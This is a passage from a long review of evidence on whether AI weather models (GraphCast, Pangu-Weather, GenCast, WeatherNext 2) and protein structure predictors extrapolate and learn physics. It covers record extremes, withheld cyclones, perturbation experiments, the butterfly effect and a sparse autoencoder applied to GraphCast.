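Biegert and colleagues also tried to separate the information in a forecast from how extreme its values are. If temperatures tend to reach about 40°C when a model forecasts 38°C, anyone who knows this can correct for it. So they used the outcomes to turn each model's forecasts into well-calibrated probabilities, and scored those. After this correction, neither kind of model was consistently better, and all the forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained somewhat less. An earlier paper on the weather of 2020, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme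 Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. Both papers measure potential performance, because the correction uses the same outcomes as the scoring, whereas a forecaster would have to learn the correction from earlier years.

The right score depends on what the forecast is for. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy penalty for false alarms does not suit people for whom missing a hazard is the worse mistake. A hospital preparing for a heatwave might reasonably have preferred the IFS, despite its false alarms.

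### Ensembles on record heat

An ensemble lets forecasters give the probability of a record, so they do not have to choose between bold and cautious forecasts. The skilled forecaster in the town could give a 50% chance of a record on unsettled days and none on the others. Meteorologists can grade such probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting a record as 1 and no record as 0. Her score is 0.05, while the alarmist, who is certain of a record every day, scores 0.9.

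Wessel and colleagues applied this score to forecasts of record heat in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. A statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, but it was still worse than the other two.

Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For example, London broke its local temperature record on 19 July 2022. In forecasts made 36 hours and 12 hours beforehand, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, while GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

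These percentages again cover only the days with records, so an ensemble could lower them just by spreading its forecasts too widely. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it gave records too much probability overall. Records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, so its low miss rate did not come from substantially overestimating the chance of records.

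Wessel and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier result. On more than 80% of heat records, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast was hotter than the average of its own ensemble, which they attribute to a single run not averaging over possible futures. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a run picked at random from the ensemble would be hotter than the average only about half the time. The high-resolution forecast must have run hotter than the ensemble in general, or contained information that the ensemble lacked. It forecast 1.52 heat records for each one that occurred, which suggests that it ran hotter, but it also used a finer grid than the ensemble did in 2022, which could have given it extra information.

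The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and ECMWF's analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used the analyses, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast clearly beat the physics-based ensemble, but developers had used the analyses in the models' later training. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, by 7% to 10% at three days and 16% to 19% at three and a half days. The stations are the best evidence because no one trained either model directly on them, but they show a smaller advantage than the analyses do.

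### Well past the old records

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) asked whether the learned ensembles keep their advantage when the weather goes far beyond a record. They tested WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast and two research models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, on weather from 2022. They measured how far a value lay beyond the record in units of the usual year-to-year variation at that place. For example, if a town's hottest July temperature typically varies by 1.5°C from year to year and its record is 40°C, two units beyond the record is 43°C.

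All four learned ensembles had a better CRPS than the physics-based ensemble for heat two days ahead when only values above the record counted. They were 18% to 34% better at the record and 55% to 62% better two units beyond it. Only 28 cases of heat went that far, and neighbouring grid points in the same heatwave may account for several of them, so the evidence against a ceiling is weaker than it looks.

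Most of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days when no record was set, which account for about 99% of it when the threshold is the record itself. The physics-based ensemble was also easy to beat on heat two units beyond the record, because it gave such heat more than eight times the probability its frequency warranted. In the 28 cases where such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the ensemble's, though the forecaster's dilemma applies to that comparison too. Giving a low probability to extreme heat that doesn't occur is a skill, but it is weak evidence that a model can predict extreme heat.

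Cold gave better evidence, with 203 cases two units beyond the record. On those, WeatherNext 2's score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. For wind, ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble throughout, while WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell slightly behind it in ten-day forecasts of cases two units beyond the record. The small GenCast was worse at every distance beyond the record.

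Van Velthoven and colleagues also questioned the evidence for a soft ceiling. Suppose the temperature tomorrow could be anywhere between 36°C and 42°C, and a model correctly forecasts the average, 39°C. If the temperature reaches 41°C, the forecast is two degrees too low, and if it reaches 42°C, three degrees. Even a model that always forecasts the average correctly would therefore make larger errors when temperatures break the record by wider margins.

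This objection weakens the argument for a ceiling but does not explain everything that Zhang and colleagues found. Averaging blurs long forecasts more than short ones, yet the IFS's lead on records was largest at short range. The choice of reference data may explain some of the rest, because Zhang and colleagues had mostly checked the learned models against ERA5 and the IFS against ECMWF's analyses. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison for two-day forecasts on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. On ERA5's heat and cold records, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all beat the IFS when the reference was ERA5, but the IFS beat all three when it was the analyses. On days with record wind, the IFS had smaller errors with either reference.

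The learned ensembles therefore predicted record heat in 2022 at least as well as the physics-based ensemble, and better by most measures. The evidence in their favor is much weaker for record wind. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing learned ensembles too.

None of these comparisons shows that a learned model can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on this ability. London first reached 40°C in July 2022, but Seville reaches it in many summers. A network trained on global data therefore has examples of such heat, and may only need to predict it in a new place. Researchers have to remove similar examples from the training data to test a model on weather that is new everywhere.

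### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned weather model could forecast tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed from the training data for FourCastNet, an early learned model, every state of the atmosphere in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This left out roughly the storms of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data, and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept.

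The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Networks whose training data included strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Networks trained without strong storms predicted that a storm would strengthen for about a day, then almost stop strengthening as its pressure neared 988 hectopascals. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day, every forecast from these networks had the pressure staying above 980 hectopascals.

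The networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones as well as the other networks did. Someone relying on the usual scores would have had no warning of the problem before the first Category 5 storm.

The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms outside the tropics, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so the relationship between pressure and wind differs. However, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the networks recovered much of their skill in that ocean. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks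 trained on the full data.

This study is stronger evidence about extrapolation than any comparison of records, because the researchers changed the training data themselves and included a control. However, it covers only one model, FourCastNet, and one kind of weather. The study required training 25 networks, each of which took about a week on four specialised chips. FourCastNet is older than GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and it gives a single forecast rather than a range of forecasts.

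Newer models do much better on real cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 storms, the two operational learned models outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones predicts storm strength better than specialised physics-based hurricane models, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. Neither result conflicts with the FourCastNet experiment, because these models had strong storms in their training data. No one has yet published forecasts from versions of them trained without those storms.

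### Borrowing from another region

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, dropping 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours over a square 100 kilometres across, according to ERA5. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and the AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimetres around Dubai. However, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, found that learned models generally capture extreme rain less well than extreme temperatures.

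Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways a model could predict a storm stronger than any earlier one in the same place. In extrapolation, it infers the extreme from weaker storms there. In translocation, it draws on storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked the same way. Dubai's rain came from a type of storm common in the middle latitudes, with a front between warm and cold air. Neither the wind nor the humidity was new to the area, but together they carried more moisture northwards than any earlier storm there. Storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had carried as much moisture and dropped at least as much rain.

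To find out which of the two GraphCast relied on, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data. They left the records for Dubai unchanged but capped 12-hour rainfall from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres. This should not have affected a model that extrapolated from Dubai's own weather, but GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the Dubai storm fell to just above 30 millimetres. The model still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly.

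This shows that GraphCast's rainfall forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not extrapolate at all. Besides lacking examples of heavy rain, the altered data paired many powerful storms with falsely low rainfall, which could have trained out any ability the model had to extrapolate. Removing the storms, as with the cyclones, would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues judged it too expensive for GraphCast.

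The five wettest storms of this kind in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023 each brought 90 millimetres or more in 12 hours. The training data included a storm with 126 millimetres, so none of the five totals was unprecedented worldwide. GraphCast's five-day forecasts still peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres. Some of this shortfall is due to blurring, which can look like a failure to extrapolate. FuXi, for example, forecast less than 33 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. The storm was equally unfamiliar in both forecasts, so unfamiliarity does not explain the difference.

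A model that borrows in this way can be very useful, especially in places with few past measurements. Because of this borrowing, whether an event breaks a record is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to forecast. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes this point about Dubai. It also describes how researchers combined the two kinds of model for the floods in North China in July 2023. They used Pangu-Weather for the large-scale weather around the region and a physics-based model for the rain within it. Their forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain were useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a physics-based global model supplied the large-scale weather.

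### Storms in a warmer climate

A warmer climate may bring weather that no region has had before, and an AI weather model would then have no examples from other regions to draw on. It also raises the question of how a known storm would have developed in warmer air. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes a test using the storm that damaged the Oroville Dam in California in 2017. The researchers ran AI forecasts from the conditions at the time, then from versions adjusted to a future climate and to a pre-industrial one. They ran the same cases through MPAS-A, a physics-based model, and compared how much the change in climate altered the forecasts from each type of model.

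Within 24 hours, the future storm in two of the learned models, AFNO and SFNO, had drifted almost all the way back to the storm that would occur in today's climate. In the milder, pre-industrial case, the learned models also responded more weakly than MPAS-A later in the storm, especially over land.

Nobody can observe the storm of 2017 in another climate, so the learned models are compared here with another model, MPAS-A, which has errors of its own. The learned models are also from 2024 or earlier. Sun and colleagues cite a more favourable study by Rackow and others, in which learned models kept fairly good short-range skill under climate change. The findings may be compatible. A model can forecast tomorrow's weather adequately in a warmer world and still underestimate how much of it is due to the warming, which is the error that matters when studying the effect of warming.

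### Proteins that switch folds

Biologists judge how unfamiliar a protein is by comparing it with the structures in the training data, since proteins have no scale from mild to extreme as weather does. AlphaFold 2 did well in the CASP contest even on proteins with no useful relative of known structure. Proteins with two different folds are a harder test. One section of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control genes, forms a bundle of helices but refolds into flat strands when RfaH binds to a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that reads it. Perhaps 4% to 5% of proteins switch folds in this way.

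For proteins that switch between two folds, AlphaFold usually predicts one fold and misses the other. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reviews attempts to predict both. In the largest, researchers used several versions of AlphaFold to generate about 300,000 structures for 92 proteins whose second fold was in the training data. They obtained the second fold for 35% of these proteins, compared with one in seven of those whose second fold was not in the training data.

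The comparison alone does not show that AlphaFold relies on memory, because seven proteins are very few. If the true success rate were still 35%, there would be about a 23% chance of at most one success in seven attempts. Stronger evidence is that AlphaFold 2 predicted several of the second folds from a single sequence, without the usual alignment of related sequences. It also sometimes predicted a fold that contradicted strong evidence in the alignment. Lee and Porter conclude that it associates sequences with structures, or pieces of structures, that it memorised in training.

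Bryant and Noé ran the protein equivalent of the cyclone experiment. They trained a version of AlphaFold 2's network, CFold, on data that left out proteins' alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly. It succeeded on small and moderate changes in which mostly the same amino acids stay in contact, such as one part of a protein swinging relative to another. It struggled with large changes and failed systematically on fold switchers, whose second fold has a different set of contacts. As in the weather results, the network did better on new cases that resembled familiar ones.

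Some researchers dispute that memory is the explanation. Wayment-Steele and colleagues divided the related sequences into 345 groups and gave AlphaFold 2 one group at a time. Twelve of the groups produced correct folds for RfaH and another fold switcher, Mad2, at least half the time. When they scrambled the groups to remove correlations between positions, AlphaFold 2 succeeded less often. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 was using evidence of both folds in the sequences.

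Lee and Porter, who are a party to this dispute, ran the same 12 groups through CFold, whose training data did not include the second folds. None of the 1,200 structures it produced matched the experiments. This suggests that the sequences alone did not contain enough evidence, but CFold trained on fewer structures than AlphaFold 2 and may be worse at using such evidence. The two findings can also both be true if AlphaFold 2 uses the correlations to choose between folds it learned in training.

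The same question arises when co-folding models predict how drugs bind to proteins. Without related sequences for the drug, these models depend even more on examples of similar molecules bound to similar proteins. Lee and Porter note that AI models have failed to generalise when predicting how proteins bind small molecules and peptides (short chains of amino acids). Other groups have found that AlphaFold needs prior knowledge to predict some binding interactions. A high average score on binding may therefore come mostly from familiar pairs, while a chemist looking for a new kind of drug needs accurate predictions for unfamiliar ones.

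## Experiments on whether the models respond as physics requires

Researchers can test a model by altering its input in a way whose physical effect is well understood and checking whether the output changes as it should. They don't have to wait for unfamiliar weather or an unfamiliar protein. Such experiments directly test the model's predictions of what would happen if conditions changed, which ordinary accuracy scores do not.

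### Disturbances in an average atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather four simple disturbances whose effects meteorologists know from theory and observation. Each experiment began with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any single state in the training data. The average would not stay still if they simply ran the model from it, so at every step they subtracted the change that the model makes to the average on its own. If N is the network, x the current state and x̄ the average, each step was

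next state = N(x) − (N(x̄) − x̄).

When x equals x̄, the next state is also x̄, so anything that develops must come from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents this. Instead, the effects spread outwards from the source in all four experiments.

In the hardest test, the researchers created an area of low pressure about five kilometres up over the North Pacific, without the winds that normally circle one. Air should start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it blows along the lines of equal pressure. Pangu-Weather predicted an inward flow of about 5 metres per second after one hour. After three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise, and after six it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure. A rough physical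 estimate is that this turn takes nine hours at that latitude. When the researchers moved the low to the equator, where the Earth's rotation deflects air very little, the wind turned more slowly.

In the hurricane experiment, researchers placed low-pressure systems of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic in average late-summer conditions. Lows weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air, a low that had intensified in moist air decayed instead, as it should. The other two experiments also gave realistic results. A weak heat source in the tropics sent waves into both hemispheres, and a disturbance in the winter jet stream produced storms with fronts.

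The low without winds is better evidence of learned physics than the dry hurricane. Hurricanes never form in dry air, so a network that had only learned to associate hurricanes with moisture would also have predicted decay. But outside the tropics a low almost never occurs without its winds, so the network had few if any examples to copy. The main limit of all four tests is that Hakim and Masanam compared the results with known patterns and did not run a physics-based model on the same disturbances. They could show that the responses had the right form and roughly the right timing, but not whether their size was right.

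### Winds that do not match the pressure

Pangu-Weather does less well on the relationship between wind and pressure in ordinary forecasts. Bonavita (2023) examined its output without altering the input in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*. Away from the equator, most of the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. The small remainder matters because it includes the flow that brings air together and makes it rise, producing cloud and rain.

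Both parts of the wind weakened as Pangu-Weather's forecasts went on, and the remainder weakened more. The IFS and the physics-based model behind ERA5 kept the two parts in nearly the same proportion as in the reanalysis. Over the ocean, the vertical air speeds that Bonavita calculated from Pangu-Weather's winds were about 40% lower than in the ERA5 model's forecasts at the same resolution. These figures come from only a few days in September 2023, though the difference between the models was large.

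Some of this is blurring from training the models to minimize average error. But Pangu-Weather lost fine detail in the first 12 to 24 hours, when the average of ECMWF's ensemble still kept it, so uncertainty about the future cannot be the whole cause.

Bonavita's findings and those of Hakim and Masanam concern a model from 2022. Newer models blur less, and some have the opposite fault. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that the total energy of the wind falls during forecasts from most models trained on squared error, but rises in FourCastNet 3, which was trained with CRPS. A thesis on the windstorm Poly, *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep learning weather prediction model*, found that Bris, a model with a finer grid, breaks some physical balances because its output contains fine-scale noise. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane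 forecasts* reports that two AI models produce realistic-looking storms whose winds depart from the expected balance with pressure, particularly near the centre. A forecaster could easily miss any of these faults on a map.

### Which starting conditions matter

Forecasters may want to know which features of today's atmosphere a coming storm depends on. With a physics-based model, they can use a companion program called an adjoint, which works backwards from the storm to calculate how much a small change at each point in today's atmosphere would alter it. They can do a similar calculation with a neural network through backpropagation, the procedure developers use to adjust the network's parameters in training.

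*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for a 36-hour forecast of Xynthia, a severe European cyclone. The two maps of sensitive regions had very similar structures, and changing the starting state according to each map had similar effects on the storm. This is stronger evidence than an accurate forecast of Xynthia would be, because the network had to respond correctly to changes as well as predict what happened. However, the study tested only one model on one storm, and judged it against another model.

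The blog post *sensitivity fields* (2025) identifies the network as the second version of FourCastNet. That version did badly when other researchers made very small changes to the starting state.

### Errors too small to matter at first

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that tiny errors in small-scale motions spread to larger ones so fast that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, which goes beyond ordinary sensitivity to the starting state. In physics-based models, very small errors grow faster than large ones, so each thousandfold reduction in the starting error adds less useful forecast time than the one before. If errors doubled every day whatever their size, each such reduction would add about ten days, without limit.

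Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models for this effect. They ran five forecasts per model from 26 June 2021, with starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. For comparison they used ICON, a German physics-based model, on a grid fine enough to simulate large shower clouds. In ICON the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where rain was falling. After two days the growth slowed to about one doubling a day.

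Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but not where it was raining. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for the rest. Selz and Craig traced the growth in these four models to numerical noise, probably because AI models round numbers more coarsely on graphics chips. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed no fast growth when run on an ordinary processor.

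The models therefore differ on whether there is a limit to how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. The limit in ICON is 12 to 13 days by the threshold Selz and Craig chose, however good the starting data. Pangu-Weather and Aurora imply that there is no limit.

Selz and Craig found no sign that this harms daily forecasts, which start with errors about 1,000 times larger than those in the test. Errors of that size grow realistically in the learned models, which also explains how FourCastNet could do well on Xynthia. But a scientist who used Pangu-Weather to study the limits of prediction would probably get the wrong answer. This is uncertain because the test used a single starting date, and because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice with a tiny change, so the evidence for the limit comes from theory and physics-based models.

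### Why better physics can give worse forecasts

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned models forecast well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. They trained networks of identical design on different parts of the data from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale motions. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them accurately and showed no butterfly effect. A network given all the variables at every time step showed rapid error growth much like that in the true equations, but its errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times larger.

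Their explanation is that the first network learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without calculating the fast ones, and so avoided the errors that calculating them introduces. Reanalysis data also leave out small, fast motions. Selz and Craig blame the training data too, but because each reanalysis state contains errors far larger than the tiny differences in their test. The toy atmosphere had no such errors, and the effect still disappeared when the fast variables were missing.

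Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network alone stayed useful for 9.3 days, and those from the one-hour network alone for 2.0 days. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network and quickly in the one-hour network. This evidence is less clear than that from the toy atmosphere, because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up, and because the fastest growth did not always occur where it was raining.

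The researchers also trained networks to predict the past from the present. A physics-based program cannot do this for long, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing these processes makes small errors grow rapidly. A network trained on reanalysis data gave useful predictions for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Its version of the atmosphere is therefore much more reversible than the real one.

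Newer ensemble models do better in some ways. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the AIFS ensemble and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They studied the spread that each model produces itself, rather than adding tiny changes. In all four, the spread grew realistically over distances of thousands of kilometres. At about 400 kilometres, only NeuralGCM started with a spread small enough to have room for rapid growth, and that spread did not grow. The other three started with nearly as much spread as they could reach, so the comparison could not show whether small errors would grow quickly in them.

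The models also differed in how energy moves between motions of different sizes. In the atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller motions to larger ones. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the AIFS had realistic amounts of energy at each size of motion but did not reproduce this transfer. NeuralGCM did, and it solves the equations for large-scale flow. These results come from the same starting date that Selz and Craig used.

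### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Chemists can run the same kind of experiment on a co-folding model by disrupting the site where a molecule binds to a protein. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place.

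Masters and colleagues altered all 11 amino acids that touch ATP. In one version they changed each to glycine, which has almost no side chain, leaving little to hold the ATP. In another they changed each to phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so the side chains filled the pocket where ATP binds. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. Separately, they kept the original protein and replaced ATP's negative tail with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel.

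To check what should happen, they simulated the forces between the atoms and measured how much of the time the molecule stayed bound.

| Change | Time bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| Contacts changed to glycine | 42% | All four keep it there |
| Contacts changed to phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 keep it there; the other two shift it but keep it near the pocket |
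| Contacts changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four keep it there |
| ATP's tail replaced, charge +1 | 0% | Little change in any model |
| ATP's tail replaced, charge +3 | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 move it partly out; the other two hardly move it |

The glycine result, taken alone, is weak evidence against the models, because in the simulation the molecule stays bound 42% of the time. The phenylalanine result is much stronger evidence. Some of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models also clearly failed the reversed-charge test, although AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 responded when the charge became large enough.

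CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues made the same changes to the binding site of MEK1, using a complex of that protein and a drug-like molecule that was not in the data. Three of the four models placed the molecule correctly in the original protein and hardly moved it after any of the changes. The researchers also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 known pairs of proteins and molecules. When it had placed the molecule correctly in the unaltered protein, it kept the same position more than half the time after each kind of change.

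The models also made errors in the other direction. Masters and colleagues added five methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which weakens its binding to an enzyme. In the simulation, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time after one addition and 6% after two. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket too early, after the first addition, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the pocket after all five.

According to Masters and colleagues, changing a few amino acids in a binding site hardly affects which related sequences and known structures a co-folding model retrieves. The model therefore works from nearly the same input and predicts nearly the same structure. This explanation fits the finding in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data.

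One objection is that the models were not built to predict what the test measures. Developers train them on molecules that do bind, so in effect they learn where a molecule goes if it binds, not whether it binds. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, make the related point that the confidence scores depend on the assumption that the interaction is real. The objection explains why a model places the molecule somewhere on the protein, but not why it places it in a pocket full of other atoms when anywhere on the surface was possible.

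The distinction matters because protein designers use co-folding models to decide which designs to make. Lu and Huang note that changes intended to stop ATP from binding did not substantially reduce the models' confidence. A designer who relied on the confidence score would therefore have no warning that ATP might not bind. Masters and colleagues did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the evidence that these proteins would not bind ATP comes from chemical reasoning and simulation.

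### The order in which a protein folds

*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) tested whether the intermediate structures from eight prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, correspond to stages of folding. It compared the series of structures from each program with laboratory evidence about how the same proteins fold. The series contained some information about folding, but they predicted the type of pathway less well than a simple rule based on features such as chain length. They also showed no correlation with measured folding speeds.

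Chang and Perez obtained a more favourable result. As Mehta describes their work, they ran AlphaFold 2 without the related sequences and template structures it usually uses. The structure then formed gradually, and the order in which its parts formed agreed with earlier simulations and with experiments that show which contacts exist midway through folding.

The two results are compatible. With a full set of related sequences, AlphaFold 2 can often reach the final shape within a few rounds, which leaves little chance to observe the order in which parts form. Without those sequences, it has to rely on what it learned about how sequences relate to shapes, which may include something about which parts can form first.

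Mehta found a similar order by altering the network itself. Weakening and slightly blurring the numbers in the Evoformer made the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, unfold gradually. Its contacts broke in the same order as when experimenters unfold ubiquitin with chemicals. Random changes of the same size produced only broken chains. Mehta does not claim that the structures show the timing or path of real folding, and the experiment used far fewer related sequences than normal.

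A network could predict contacts in a realistic order even if it had learned nothing about the forces involved. In a real chain, amino acids that are close together along the sequence tend to make contact first because they meet more often, and a network may also find those contacts easiest to predict. A better test would use proteins that fold in an unexpected order, or mutations that change the order without changing the final shape.

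### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Nobody has a complete account of the forces on a folding protein or of every process in the atmosphere, so it is hard to say exactly what a network should have learned. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this difficulty by using simulated planets, whose motion follows from Newton's law of gravity. The force between a star of mass M and a planet of mass m at distance r is

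F = GMm / r²,

where G is a constant of nature. They trained a network on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict new positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. Its forces were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula to describe them, they did not get Newton's law. They got a complicated expression with no physical meaning, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

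The main objection is that the network should not be faulted for failing to learn about force, because its original task did not require it. A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, as Kepler found before Newton was born, and a few past positions are enough to work out which ellipse. A network could learn this geometry and predict the orbit correctly without representing force.

The objection explains the result, but predicting accurately is still different from knowing the mechanism. Newton's law and the known shape of a planet's orbit give the same future positions as long as nothing happens to the star. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law would predict that a planet on a circular orbit was moving just fast enough to escape. Someone who knew only the shape of the orbit would predict that the planet would keep going round.

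The objection limits what the experiment can show about other networks. Three bodies of similar mass don't follow a simple curve like an ellipse, so a network trained to predict their paths might have to learn something closer to the force law. The atmosphere doesn't follow a simple curve either, which may be why Pangu-Weather turned the wind in roughly the right way around a low-pressure area that had no winds of its own.

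## What has been found inside the models

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed a model's input and compared the output with what physics requires. They can also inspect all the numbers that a network calculates in between, change any of them, and run the model again. However, it is hard to work out what these numbers represent.

Suppose a number inside a weather model is high wherever there is a hurricane. People might draw three conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that the number is correlated with hurricanes, which researchers can confirm by comparing it with weather maps. A stronger conclusion is that the model uses the number to forecast hurricanes. The correlation doesn't establish this, just as a barometer needle can fall before a storm without causing it. Researchers have to change the number and see whether the forecast changes.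 The strongest conclusion is that real hurricanes develop in the way the model calculates them, which requires evidence from real storms. Even a complete account of the model would not be enough, because a model can reach the right forecast through steps that don't occur in the atmosphere.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each point of its mesh, GraphCast stores a list of 512 numbers, which it updates in each of its 16 rounds of calculation. Researchers call each position in the list a neuron. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things, but a combination of neurons can distinguish them. In a network with only two neurons, for example, desert heat might raise the first neuron alone, while a cyclone raises both in the ratio 3 to 4. A value of 3 in the first neuron could then come from either, but the pair (3, 0) means heat and the pair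 (3, 4) means a cyclone.

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for such combinations in GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a method they adapted from research on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. They ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly state in about 40 years of ERA5 and saved the lists from the eighth round, halfway through. This gave them 2.39 billion lists. For each list v, the autoencoder calculates

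α = TopK(W_enc(v − b)),

v̂ = W_dec α + b.

The autoencoder first subtracts b, a fixed list of 512 numbers. It then multiplies the result by the table W_enc to get one score for each pattern in the collection. Researchers call these patterns features, and the version that MacMillan and Ouellette studied most closely had 4,096 of them. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives α, the list of activations. The table W_dec holds the features, each a fixed pattern of 512 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each active feature by its activation, adds up the results and adds b back. The total, v̂, should be close to the original list v, and training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the difference. In the two-neuron example, the cyclone feature would be the pattern (0.6, 0.8), and the list (3, 4) would be five times that pattern.

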